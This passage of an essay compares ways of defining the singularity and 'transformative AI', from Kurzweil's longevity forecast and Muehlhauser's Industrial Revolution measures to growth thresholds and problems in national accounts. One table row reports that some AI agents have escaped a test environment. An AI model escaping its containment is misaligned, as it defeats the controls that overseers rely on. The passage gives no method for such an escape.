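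Kurzweil expects a smooth curve and says only that seeing ahead will be difficult. The article somewhat overstates his view when it contrasts Altman's gradual version with Kurzweil's, which it describes as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman describes the same curve as Kurzweil, and writes that it always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims, says that as far as he knows, nobody claiming that we have reached the Singularity has defined the term. Musk's "point of no return" comes close to a definition, but Musk didn't say how anyone could recognise it. Marcus checks several definitions and argues that people can still switch AI off, that they haven't merged with it, and that it falls far short of Good's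 machine. He also lists ten tasks that he thinks an AI as good as the best humans should manage, and counted no more than two that systems at the time could do. AI has improved since then, but other people can use his list to repeat the count.

| Meaning of "the singularity" | Had it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI far surpasses people at every intellectual activity | No |
| People can no longer control technology | No, although some AI agents have escaped a test environment |
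| People merge with AI through brain-computer connections | No |
| Nobody can foresee what comes next | Partly, and it was partly true before |
| AI helps to improve AI | Yes |
| There is no way back | Nobody can know yet |

People could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about whether the singularity had begun. Altman said that humanity was past the event horizon, then said a year and a half later that it was on the eve of the singularity.

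### Turning one claim into a test

To operationalise a claim is to state it precisely enough that observers could agree whether it had come true. Kurzweil's forecast of "longevity escape velocity", when life expectancy rises by more than a year each year, is a good candidate for this because it concerns people's lives and he expects it around the end of the 2020s.

Suppose a woman of 65 can expect to live 20 more years, to 85. If she can still expect 20 more years when she is 66, her expected age at death has risen by a year, to 86. Official tables give the remaining life expectancy at each age rather than following individuals. An American of 60 can expect about four more years than an American of 65. If people's remaining life expectancy didn't fall over a five-year period, those who were 60 at the start would have just as many years left at 65. The official figure for 65-year-olds would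 therefore rise by about four years over that period.

| Decision | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Remaining life expectancy at 65 | Shows gains among older people, not fewer deaths in childhood |
| Population | Everyone living in the United States | Prevents a few healthy millionaires from settling the question |
| Threshold | A rise of at least four years in five | Means that people on average lose no remaining years as they age |
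| Date | The five years start no later than 2032 | Allows two years' grace after the end of the 2020s |
| Judge | The US National Center for Health Statistics | Publishes the figures for other purposes |

The five-year period matters because a single year can mislead. American life expectancy at birth rose by 1.1 years in 2022, mainly because fewer people died of COVID-19. Someone who looked only at that year could have concluded that escape velocity had arrived.

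The finished claim is that remaining life expectancy at 65 in the United States will rise by at least four years over some five-year period that starts by 2032. It rose by about two years between 2000 and 2019, so the pace would have to increase roughly eightfold. The last possible period ends in 2037, and the official figures needed to test the claim should be available by 2039.

This version loses some of what Kurzweil means. He might be right about the medicine and still fail the test because few people could get it. If a tenth of Americans lost no remaining life expectancy as they aged and the rest gained at the old rate, the average would rise by less than one year over the five years. The figure also doesn't show whether the extra years are healthy, whether AI or something more ordinary produced them, or whether the gains will continue after the five years. It also leaves out most of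 what he hopes to gain from merging with machines.

In exchange, the claim can be proved wrong, and the size of the predicted change is clear. A doubter can bet against it today without first agreeing on what a transformed human life would be like. Even a failure could be informative. A rise of two years over five years would miss the threshold, but it would be about four times the recent pace and would mean that something important had happened to old age. Under the original wording, Kurzweil could look at the same result and call his prediction essentially correct, while his critics could call it wrong.

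## How large was the Industrial Revolution, and can it serve as a yardstick?

Whether four extra years of life in old age seems like a lot depends on what earlier technologies achieved. The largest gains on record followed the Industrial Revolution, so people often use it as the standard for later changes. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to work out how large those gains were. He partly wanted to know how much a future technology would have to achieve to count as "transformative", a word his colleagues were already applying to AI.

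### Six measures

Muehlhauser looked for measures of human well-being with estimates that went back to about 1000 BC and settled on six.

| Measure | Around 1800 | Around 2000 | Basis of the earlier figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Up to 30 years | About 66 years | A line that Muehlhauser drew to match historians' views |
| GDP per person (1990 dollars) | $195 | $6,539 | Inferred from population growth |
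| People in extreme poverty | 84% (1820) | 24% (1992) | A line that Muehlhauser drew |
| Energy used per person per day | 38,000 kilocalories | 230,000 kilocalories | Archaeology and comparison, for the leading regions only |
| War-making capacity | 0.5 points | 250 points | One historian's guesses |
| People living in democracies | 0.7% | A little over half | Assumed to be zero |

The evidence for early life expectancy is scattered. Skeletons from northern Egypt suggest about 21 years in the late Stone Age, and Chinese family records suggest 26 to 33 years between 1644 and 1899. None of the ancient or medieval estimates that Muehlhauser found reached 45. Historians seem to think the average stayed between 25 and 30, so he drew a gently rising line between those values. In his figures, life expectancy varied by about 5 years before industrialisation and then rose by about 36.

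The income figures are less direct. Nobody in the ancient world collected them, and *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, in the magazine Asterisk, notes that systematic estimates of national income did not begin until at least the seventeenth century. Muehlhauser took his figures from the economist Brad DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). DeLong noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when people were richer. Each extra $1,165 of average income was associated with one more percentage point of population growth a year. He assumed that this relationship had always held and used population growth to calculate earlier incomes.

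The method gives some strange results. World population had stopped growing in the thirteenth century, so DeLong's figure for 1300 is $89 per person, lower than his $92 for a million years BC, the time of *Homo erectus*.

DeLong also adjusted for new kinds of goods. He estimated that three-quarters of the world's spending now goes on things that nobody could buy in 1800, such as antibiotics and air travel, and he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in income since then by about four. This raised the growth in income per person between 1800 and 2000 from about eightfold ($722 to $6,103) to 34-fold. Some adjustment is reasonable, because few people today would accept their present income if they could spend it only on goods from 1800. But this adjustment makes the measured size of the Industrial Revolution depend heavily on one rough guess.

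Other income series have the same problem. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background report for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world economic growth. One is DeLong's, and the other began with the economist Angus Maddison. Maddison wrote in *The World Economy* (2003) that the most comprehensive evidence before 1820 is for population. The economic historian Emanuele Felice, quoted in DeLong's *Must-read* (2016), complains that such comparisons assume that differences in the cost of living between countries stayed the same for centuries or even millennia.

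The figures for poverty and democracy have no early data behind them. Estimates of extreme poverty (living on less than a dollar a day, adjusted for prices) start in 1820, and ratings of political systems start in 1800. Muehlhauser is confident, surely rightly, that almost nobody lived in a modern democracy before 1800. He would have preferred to measure the share of people who were not enslaved, but gave up because the evidence was too patchy. While researching it, he changed his mind several times about whether that share would have followed the same curve as the other measures.

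### How Morris awards points

The figures for energy and war come from the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris. In *Social Development* (2010), he set out an index comparing the most advanced parts of the West and the East since 14,000 BC. He defines social development as a group's ability to master its surroundings and "get things done". He stresses that a high score doesn't make a society happier or morally better.

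Morris scores four traits: energy captured per person, the size of the largest city (as a sign of how well a society can organise itself), war-making capacity, and information technology. The region that led on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for it, and all other scores are scaled in proportion to that. He gives the traits equal weight because he sees no good reason to favour any of them.

Here is how the West's score for 1800 works. People in Britain and France captured about 38,000 kilocalories each per day, counting food, fuel and raw materials, compared with 230,000 in the United States in 2000:

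250 × 38,000/230,000 ≈ 41.3 points

London had about 900,000 people, and Tokyo had about 26.7 million in 2000, which gives London 8.4 points. Morris adds 0.5 points for war-making. For information technology, he scores the population's literacy and numeracy out of 100 and multiplies the result by a number for the speed and reach of the available media. That number is 2.5 for the West in 2000 and 0.01 for every society before electrical communication. The West's literacy score in 1800 was about 29, so it gets 0.29 points. The total is about 50.5. (Morris's own table gives 50.6, because it has a slightly higher figure for energy.)

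| Trait (the West) | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 41.4 | 100.3 | 250.0 |
| Largest city | 8.4 | 61.8 | 156.4 |
| War-making | 0.5 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Information technology | 0.3 | 3.2 | 250.0 |
| Total | 50.6 | 170.2 | 906.4 |

War-making accounts for a third of the West's gain in the twentieth century, and information technology for another third. The scoring rule explains why. If a region leads on a trait in 2000 after that trait has grown *k*-fold, its gain over the period is:

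250 × (1 − 1/*k*)

Energy per person grew 2.5-fold in the twentieth century, which adds 150 points to Morris's index. Morris thinks war-making capacity grew about 50-fold, which adds 245.

Morris calls the 50-fold figure "no more than a guesstimate" and considers 100-fold just as plausible. He based the estimate on comparisons between weapons. An ordinary rifle of 1900 fired 20 to 30 rounds a minute and a modern one can fire more than 700, but nobody has an exact way to compare a battleship with a stealth bomber. Morris points out that choosing 100-fold over 50-fold hardly affects his index, because it would add 247.5 points instead of 245. For the same reason, the index is a poor measure of very large changes. A trait that had grown a thousandfold would add only about 5 points more than one that had grown 50-fold.

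The guess matters much more to Muehlhauser, who uses the war-making score by itself. War-making capacity rose 500-fold between 1800 and 2000 by Morris's main figures, and about 2,000-fold by his alternative figures.

Muehlhauser admits that weapons are an odd measure of well-being. He uses them as a sign of general technological power because, he argues, a society that can fly bombs around the world can also fly passengers, and one that can mass-produce chemical weapons can probably mass-produce fertiliser and penicillin. This argument is fair for much of history, when soldiers and farmers both relied on iron and horses, but it is weaker for the nuclear age. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb with at least 70 times the explosive power of everything the US Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany in three years, but nobody's ability to live as they wished had grown nearly that much.

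### Is the flat line real?

On Muehlhauser's chart, all six curves run almost flat for 2,800 years and then turn sharply upward soon after 1800. He concluded that no other change in recorded history, good or bad, comes close to the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that the Black Death killed nearly 10 percent of the world's people within a decade, yet he found no lasting effect on any of his measures. The rise of Rome, the spread of Christianity and Islam, and the invention of printing hardly show up either. He leaves out farming because it began before written records.

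Muehlhauser uses the result to judge the size of other possible changes. A universal cure for cancer would raise American life expectancy by about 2.8 years, less than a tenth of the global rise that followed industrialisation. He presumes that the economic gains would be roughly comparable in size, and that the effects on his other measures, such as political freedom, would be even smaller.

The early part of the chart is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the six curves are smooth before 1800 because Muehlhauser drew them that way or assumed a value of zero, so they would look smooth whatever had happened in those centuries. He acknowledges that a true record of life expectancy would have downward spikes for plagues. A linear axis also makes early changes look flat when later ones are much larger.

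The upward turn is real. No plausible correction to the data would give a medieval society a life expectancy of 66. Energy capture in the West rose by less than a quarter between the height of the Roman Empire and 1800, then sixfold over the next two centuries, which is a sharp change of slope even on a logarithmic axis.

It is less clear that the Industrial Revolution caused all of it. Muehlhauser assumes it did for convenience, but says that this is "quite plausibly wrong". Vaccines, sewers and the discovery that germs cause disease accounted for much of the rise in life expectancy, and steam engines did not lead to all of these in any simple way. The timing also raises doubts. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain to between about 1760 and 1830, but average life expectancy worldwide was still only about 32 in 1900. On DeLong's figures without the adjustment for new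 goods, income per person rose by just 9 percent between 1800 and 1850, so an economist measuring the Industrial Revolution in 1850 by its effect on the average person in the world would have found only a modest improvement.

### Better technology, more people

A more basic objection is that income per person was bound to miss most of the progress people made before 1800. Suppose that a better plough doubles the amount of food a valley can grow. At first everyone eats well, so more children survive and couples marry earlier. After a few generations the valley has twice as many people, each with about as much food as before, so a comparison of incomes would show no gain from the plough. The economist Thomas Malthus described this process in 1798.

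In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong attacks an old newspaper column in which the economist Steven Landsburg wrote that "nothing happened" for the first 99,800 years of modern human existence. DeLong quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who says that flat incomes reflect Malthusian population growth and that human capabilities "grew steadily". DeLong's figures support this. Between 1000 BC and 1800, income per person rose by only about half, but the population grew from 50 million to 900 million, so total output rose almost 28-fold.

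DeLong tries to measure the technology itself with an index, *H*:

*H* = average income × √population

If the population doubles and income stays the same, as in the valley, *H* rises by a factor of √2, or about 41 percent. The square root is a compromise between a power of 0, which would make the index equal to income per person, and a power of 1, which would make it equal to total output. Extra people have to share the same land, so supporting them at the same income takes better technology, but they also bring more labor and ideas. DeLong says he would not insist on the square root.

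| Period | *H* at the start | *H* at the end | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8000 BC to 1000 BC | 0.062 | 0.147 | 2.4 |
| 1000 BC to AD 1500 | 0.147 | 0.46 | 3.1 |
| 1500 to 1770 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| 1770 to 1870 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1870 to 2024 | 1.0 | 27.1 | 27 |

On this index, technology improved more than sevenfold between the first farms and 1500. The index also puts the main break in growth later, at 1870. *H* grew by a slightly smaller factor during the century of steam engines and cotton mills than during the preceding period of ocean trade, though in about a third of the time. Anyone who says that a technology will be "as big as the Industrial Revolution" could therefore mean a gain of 41 percent or one of almost fortyfold, depending on whether they stop at 1870 or include everything since.

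DeLong calls his assumptions heroic, and his early values depend on the same uncertain population and income figures as before. He also has no way to value luxuries, culture or the technologies that rulers used to dominate other people. But his objection is a good one if the question is how far a technology changed the world, because a planet with 18 times as many people is a very different place.

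The objection weakens Muehlhauser's own claim less, because that claim is about how well people lived. If the number of farmers in the valley doubles and they are all as hungry as before, the average farmer's life has not improved. Some people would count the extra lives as a benefit in their own right, but that is a moral judgement that income data cannot settle.

### What the averages leave out

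Muehlhauser wanted to include how people felt about their lives and how well they got on with family, friends and neighbours, but he found no long-run data on either. People who live today in conditions like those before 1800 tend to report low life satisfaction, which suggests that industrialisation made people happier. But people also get used to their circumstances, so a medieval farmer who had known nothing else may have been fairly content. Muehlhauser thinks it is hard to say whether a curve of happiness would have turned upward after 1800 like the others.

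The gap matters even more for farming. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, guesses in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* that farming made life worse for the average person. Nomadic bands mostly had little formal hierarchy and no slaves, while almost every early farming state had rulers and slaves. Violent deaths may have roughly doubled. He found no clear benefit to the average person in height, infant mortality or life expectancy.

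Karnofsky holds this view tentatively. Some studies of skeletons put life expectancy before farming at about 20, while studies of present-day hunter-gatherers suggest about 35. If the lower figure is right, he says, health may have been improving slowly throughout history. He also lists 16 aspects of life and marks half of them, including mental health, friendship and job satisfaction, as "Unknown" for the whole period from 10,000 BC to 1800.

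Over much of the same period, daily energy use per person in the leading Western region rose from about 5,000 kilocalories in 10,000 BC to 31,000 in Roman Italy. Karnofsky therefore asks whether people were becoming richer and more powerful without becoming better off. The empowerment criterion counts power and quality of life together, but in early farming societies power may have grown for thousands of years without quality of life improving.

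Averages also don't show who gained. Morris's energy figures for 1800 describe Britain and France, not India or the Congo. While world income per person rose between 1800 and 1860, the number of enslaved people in the United States increased from about 900,000 to almost four million. Many of them grew cotton, which British mills needed. Similarly, the democracy ratings treat Switzerland as a full democracy from 1848, although Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

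### Farming, printing and industry compared

The table compares three revolutions, using populations and incomes from DeLong and energy figures for the leading Western region from Morris. It attributes everything that happened in each period to that period's revolution, which overstates the effect of all three.

| Measure | Farming (10,000 BC to 1000 BC) | Printing (1500 to 1600) | Industry (1800 to 2000) |
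|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 4 million to 50 million (×12.5) | 425 million to 545 million (×1.3) | 900 million to 6.3 billion (×7) |
| Income per person | $93 to $127 (×1.4) | $138 to $141 (×1.02) | $195 to $6,539 (×34) |
| Energy per person per day, kilocalories | 5,000 to 20,000 (×4) | 27,000 to 29,000 (×1.07) | 38,000 to 230,000 (×6) |

Farming was the largest of the three by population, and industry was by far the largest by income. Industry also ranks first by energy, but only because the column for farming stops at 1000 BC. Extending it to AD 1 would raise farming's energy figure to 6.2-fold, slightly ahead of industry, and its population figure to more than 40-fold.

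These rankings also depend on comparing multiples. Comparing absolute increases instead puts industry first on every row, since it added more than five billion people and farming added 46 million. Multiples suit a question about how thoroughly a change remade the world of its time, while absolute increases are more useful for asking how many lives it affected.

Printing comes last in every row, but people at the time thought its effect was enormous. In 1620 the philosopher Francis Bacon wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass had "changed the appearance and state of the whole world", as quoted at the start of the University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?* Morris's index gives the press little weight, partly because he treats print as a cheaper way of producing written material, with no multiplier of its own. Doubling the West's information technology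 scores for 1500 to 1800 to reflect printing would add less than a third of a point to its total for 1800.

Economists have not found an effect of printing in national income figures either. The economic historian Gregory Clark called its effect on the whole economy "unmeasurably small", because books were a tiny part of what people bought. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar looked for the effect in cities instead. He reported that the price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and that European cities that had set up presses before 1500 grew 60 percent faster over the next century than similar cities that had not.

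Cities near Mainz, where Gutenberg built his press, tended to get presses earlier because printers carried the secret from there. Distance from Mainz had not predicted city growth before printing arrived, so Dittmar could use it to check whether printers had chosen places that were already about to prosper. He still found that printing had a large effect on growth. He suggests that cheap textbooks on arithmetic and bookkeeping helped merchants, and he finds the largest benefits in ports.

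This is strong evidence that printing mattered more than the income figures suggest, but it doesn't show that Europe as a whole grew 60 percent faster. Cities then grew mainly by attracting migrants, so part of a city's growth came at the expense of other towns and villages. City population figures also leave out some of printing's most important effects, such as those on religion and science.

### Would these measures detect a change in human nature?

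Morris's scale has no upper limit. He expects both East and West to reach at least 5,000 points by 2100, about 5.5 times the West's score in 2000. The West's score rose by almost the same factor in the twentieth century. His forecast therefore implies about as much progress in this century as in the last, while Kurzweil expects a thousand times as much.

But even a very high score would not show whether people themselves had changed. Muehlhauser's measures have the same limit. A rise in life expectancy from 75 to 111 would count for no more than the rise from 30 to 66, although only the later rise would alter human nature.

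Mind uploading would cause a stranger problem, because most of these measures divide something by the number of people. Suppose a typical American uses 230,000 kilocalories a day and runs a thousand software copies of herself, each of which uses 2,000. If the copies count as people, energy use per person falls to about 2,200 kilocalories, roughly half Morris's figure for hunter-gatherers in the last Ice Age. If they don't, it rises almost tenfold.

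## What thresholds have others set for a transformative technology?

Muehlhauser charted the Industrial Revolution to explain a threshold his colleagues had already set. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was choosing causes for Open Philanthropy to fund, and he asked whether anything in each field could compare with the most significant developments in history, which he thought was usually not the case.

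His definition concerns effects, so it doesn't matter whether a machine is conscious or thinks like a person. An AI that read scientific papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify by speeding up science enough, even if it could do little else.

### What would count as transformative AI

Karnofsky admitted that this definition leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed version. AI meets it in any of these cases:

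- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of human workers.
- It is a surveillance system, an autonomous weapon or another technology centred on AI, and it becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

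Only the test based on jobs and wages contains a number, and observers could apply it as soon as the AI existed. Karnofsky accepts either half of the test, and AI that could do every desk job but no physical work might meet the wage half without meeting the jobs half. This is because most of the world's workers live in poorer countries, where many of them farm, build or cook, while a large part of the world's wages goes to office workers in rich countries. The other two cases depend on what people later decide caused a transition, and historians still dispute what caused the Industrial Revolution.

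Fixing the list of jobs at 2016 avoids a problem with similar tests, such as the investor Vinod Khosla's proposed threshold of 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) points out that the set of human tasks changes as machines take some over, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800. If observers keep updating the list, machines can take over one kind of work after another without ever reaching 80 percent, because people keep moving to new work. With a fixed list the threshold is definite, but people who have moved to other jobs may hardly notice when machines cross it.

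Karnofsky meant a transition far larger than the so-called second and third industrial revolutions, but many readers took his definition to mean something much smaller. In a later note for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a more modest change.

Muehlhauser also said that the effects can come later than the AI if they are more or less "locked in" when it arrives, as those of the Industrial Revolution may have been by 1810. Average world income had barely risen by 1850, so someone applying this test in 1810 would have had to forecast the effects accurately.

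### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that people use "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. Consultants use it for what AI is doing to banking, while Karnofsky uses it for a change on the scale of the invention of farming. They found other definitions no clearer. One required "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying what counted as radical, and another covered everything from AI that performs a single narrow task to superintelligence.

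"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" suggests describing a change by how hard it is to reverse, how many areas of life it affects (its breadth) and how much it alters them (its extremity). It uses these dimensions to define three levels of transformative change.

| Level | What it requires | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons |
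| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | The same breadth, and radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being | Farming, the Industrial Revolution |

A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it, whatever the group's knowledge and resources. Nobody can remove the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, even if a country dismantles its own, so great powers have to plan their wars differently permanently. Nuclear weapons did much less to change how people cook, study or earn a living. Electricity changed all of these, and trying to get rid of it now would probably kill huge numbers of people. But electricity by itself did not shift long-run measures of human well-being as sharply as the Industrial Revolution did.

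These levels improve on a single threshold, but the lowest has no minimum size. The QWERTY keyboard, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite as a technology that people can't easily abandon, has dominated typing since the nineteenth century. If typing counts as a domain, the QWERTY layout could be narrowly transformative.

Breadth is also hard to judge. The contraceptive pill has one medical use, which suggests the lowest level, but it also affected education, work and marriage. Its level depends on whether we count a technology's uses or the parts of life it changes.

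No technology clearly reached the highest level on its own. Historians disagree about whether the steam engine caused the Industrial Revolution, and clusters of inventions may have mattered more. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI could be an exception because it is a method for producing many technologies, such as language processing and robot learning. AI therefore qualifies more easily than steam if it is counted as one technology.

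### General-purpose technologies

Electricity is also a standard example of a general-purpose technology, a term economists used long before anyone wrote about transformative AI. Such a technology starts with a lot of room for improvement, eventually becomes widely used for many purposes, and has many spillover effects, including further inventions. Early electric lighting was weak and expensive, but better generators and cables later brought electric motors into factories and refrigerators into homes.

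Nuclear weapons don't qualify because they have so few uses, and neither does the contraceptive pill. The definition sets no minimum effect on output or on people's lives, so it identifies a type of technology but not how large a change it must cause. It also depends on what "eventually" happens, which makes it much easier to apply in hindsight.

The economic gains can take decades to appear, and productivity may seem to fall at first. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a pattern that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm moves 20 of its 100 workers from production to redesigning its procedures around AI, and its sales drop by a fifth. Statisticians still count all 100 workers but don't count the new procedures as output, so they record a 20 percent fall in productivity. When the 20 workers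 return and the new procedures raise output, the statistics show a jump. Both the fall and the jump misrepresent what the technology did in that year.

### Perez's technological revolutions

The economist Carlota Perez looks for a whole cluster of changes. Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, describe four elements:

- an input, such as a fuel or a material, that almost every industry can use and that keeps getting cheaper
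- new infrastructure that widens markets and makes transport or communication cheaper
- a set of connected innovations in products and methods of production
- a new "common sense" about the best way to invest, organise a business and live

Mass production, for example, combined cheap oil, a road network, cars, synthetic materials, standard products and suburban life. Perez dates its start to 1908. Her other revolutions begin in 1771 with mechanised cotton mills, in 1829 with steam railways, in 1875 with cheap steel and electricity, and in 1971 with microelectronics.

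Perez's criteria require more than a clever invention, and observers could check several of them while a revolution is under way. A falling price and the length of a new railway are easy to record, but the new common sense is much harder to identify. Other scholars divide the same history differently. Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum counts four industrial revolutions, while the historian David Landes counted three. Perez and Murray Leach say that nobody can prove such a scheme correct, because each one is a theory built around a particular question.

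Perez's scheme doesn't rank revolutions by size either. It lists AI among the technologies of the fifth revolution, alongside the internet and robotics, so AI might not count as a revolution in its own right. All five of her revolutions fall within the period that Muehlhauser treats as the aftermath of a single revolution. A technology could therefore be as important as railways by her criteria and still fall far short of Open Philanthropy's threshold.

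### How fast would the economy have to grow?

A threshold based on growth is easier to test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an Open Philanthropy report that sets the threshold at growth in total output of at least 30 percent a year after inflation, about ten times the industrial-age average. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* uses a similar tenfold threshold for "explosive growth".

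If output grows at a rate *g*, the time it takes to double is:

years to double = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

An economy growing by 30 percent a year doubles in 0.693/0.262, or about 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent. If population stayed constant, average income would double in the same time as the economy. At 30 percent a year, the economy would grow 30 times larger in the 13 years a child spends in school from age five to 18.

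The size of the change also depends on how long the growth lasts. With a constant population, growth of 30 percent a year would take about 8 years to match the eightfold rise in income per person between 1800 and 2000, and more than 13 years to match DeLong's adjusted figure of 34-fold. A single year at that rate would raise income per person by only 30 percent, so the threshold needs a minimum duration as well as a rate.

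*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) sets a much lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields, so it rises when people use the same workers and machines more effectively.

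If the historical average is about 1 percent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. Output per worker would grow faster, because higher productivity also encourages investment. In a standard growth model where capital earns a third of all income, output per worker would eventually grow by 4.5 to 7.5 percent a year, doubling every 10 to 16 years. China's grew even faster for three decades after 1980, partly because the country adopted technology that already existed elsewhere. Such growth would be unprecedented in the richest countries, which have no one to catch up with.

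An AI could therefore pass the 2025 threshold and still fall well short of the 30 percent threshold. Current growth is far below both. Syverson (2026) describes a rise in American productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, an increase of only about half.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" scenario in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. Spread over four years, that is about 7 percent a year, or 9 percent if it comes on top of ordinary growth of 2 percent. Even the higher rate would be less than a third of the growth that another group requires.

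Trammell and Korinek instead look for a break in long-standing economic patterns. Industrial countries have long had fairly stable growth in output per person and a fairly stable division of income between workers and owners of capital. They think AI may be transformative by breaking one or both of these patterns. This test would count a change in which growth stays normal but most people lose their wages, which a growth threshold would miss. But labour's share of American income was already drifting down before generative AI arrived, so the test still needs a rule for how far it must fall to count as a break.

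### A century of progress in a decade

In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a statement on AI from leading economists and researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. According to Forbes (2026), the statement says that AI could drive an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in a vastly shorter time. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal were among the organisers, but that sentence uses neither of the growth thresholds from their own research.

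In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, asks readers in a summary to imagine everything they would expect by 2125 if progress continued at the pace of the last hundred years, and then to imagine all of it arriving within ten years.

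Compressing history like this shows why speed matters to governments. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945. At ten times the speed, governments would have had eight months to prepare instead of 80.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast mainly on the supply of researchers. They estimate that the amount of thinking AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold each year, and conclude that progress would speed up dramatically once AI could replace human researchers, even if AI never learned to improve itself and developers stopped adding computing power.

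Fisher and Severini raise a difficulty for such forecasts. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, keeping progress steady for a century would require about 200 times as much research at the end as at the beginning. Fitting that century of progress into a decade would require another tenfold increase, to about 2,000 times the original amount. But twentyfold growth each year would reach that level in less than three years, so falling research productivity is not enough to rule out the forecast.

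A stronger objection, which also applies to Kurzweil's fast-thinking scientists, is that research needs more than thinking. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes work by the economist Ben Jones on what would slow down an economy with unlimited artificial intelligence. Scientists would still have to run physical experiments, regulators would have to approve the results, and people would have to adopt them. Progress in mathematics or software could therefore speed up much more than progress in medicine.

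The measure resembles Kurzweil's "years of progress", and nobody can count progress directly under either. Someone could list the changes they expect by 2126 and check in 2036 how much of the list had arrived, but a list made in 1925 would have left out the transistor and might have included many things that never came. The measure also describes a normal century's worth of change at ten times the normal speed, so the same change spread over a hundred years would be no larger than people today would expect.

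Growth thresholds can also be expressed as compressed progress, which makes them easier to compare. The table uses assumed ordinary growth rates of 1 percent a year for total factor productivity and 3 percent for output.

| Threshold | Years of ordinary growth in one decade |
|---|---|
| Total factor productivity grows 3 to 5 times as fast as usual | 30 to 49 |
| Output grows by 20 percent a year (Nordhaus's singularity) | 62 |
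| Output grows by 30 percent a year | 89 |
| A century of progress in a decade | 100 |

If better technology raises output as much as it has in the past, MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is therefore close to the 30 percent threshold. But output might rise much less than technology advances, and the statistics might not record all of the rise.

### What national accounts may miss

Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that official statistics would show an AI transformation only after a long delay. One reason is that so many people use AI for free. In 2025 OpenAI had an estimated 400 million weekly users, but only about 15.5 million, or less than 4 percent, subscribed to its standard paid service.

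Statisticians also have trouble seeing changes in how people work. Economists use input-output tables to trace what each industry buys from the others. If such tables had existed when factories began to use steam engines, they would have shown growing purchases of engines and growing sales of cotton, but not that spinners had left their cottages to work under a supervisor in a town. Seeing that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. A law firm that replaces most of its junior staff with AI might look unchanged in the tables if it still buys software and sells legal advice.

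Measured output can even fall while people become better off. Suppose a public health service spends $100 million a year on nurses who advise patients by telephone, and a chatbot replaces them with equally good advice for $10 million. Statisticians who value the service by what it costs would record a 90 percent fall in output, though patients get the same help and $90 million is available for something else. Spending that money could eventually raise output elsewhere, but at first the improvement would move the economy further from a growth threshold.

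Coyle and Poquiz recommend measuring how much time people save. They cite the economist Ha-Joon Chang, who argued that the washing machine changed the world more than the internet did because it freed so many women from hours of housework. GDP leaves out unpaid housework, but a time-use survey would show the change, and everyone understands hours. But a person who loses a full-time job to AI also gains 40 free hours a week, so researchers would need to know whether people wanted the time.

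Mismeasurement matters more for low thresholds than for high ones. If true productivity growth rose from 1 to 3 percent a year and statisticians missed one percentage point of it, they would record 2 percent and conclude that AI had not reached the 2025 threshold. The same error would hardly affect a test for 30 percent growth.

### Scoring an invention

Some authors have tried to avoid these problems by giving inventions a score. Torres (2022), in *The Transform-o-meter*, rates an invention or idea from 1 to 5 on six criteria, adds up the ratings and converts the total to a scale with a maximum of 100:

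score = (sum of the six ratings / 30) × 100

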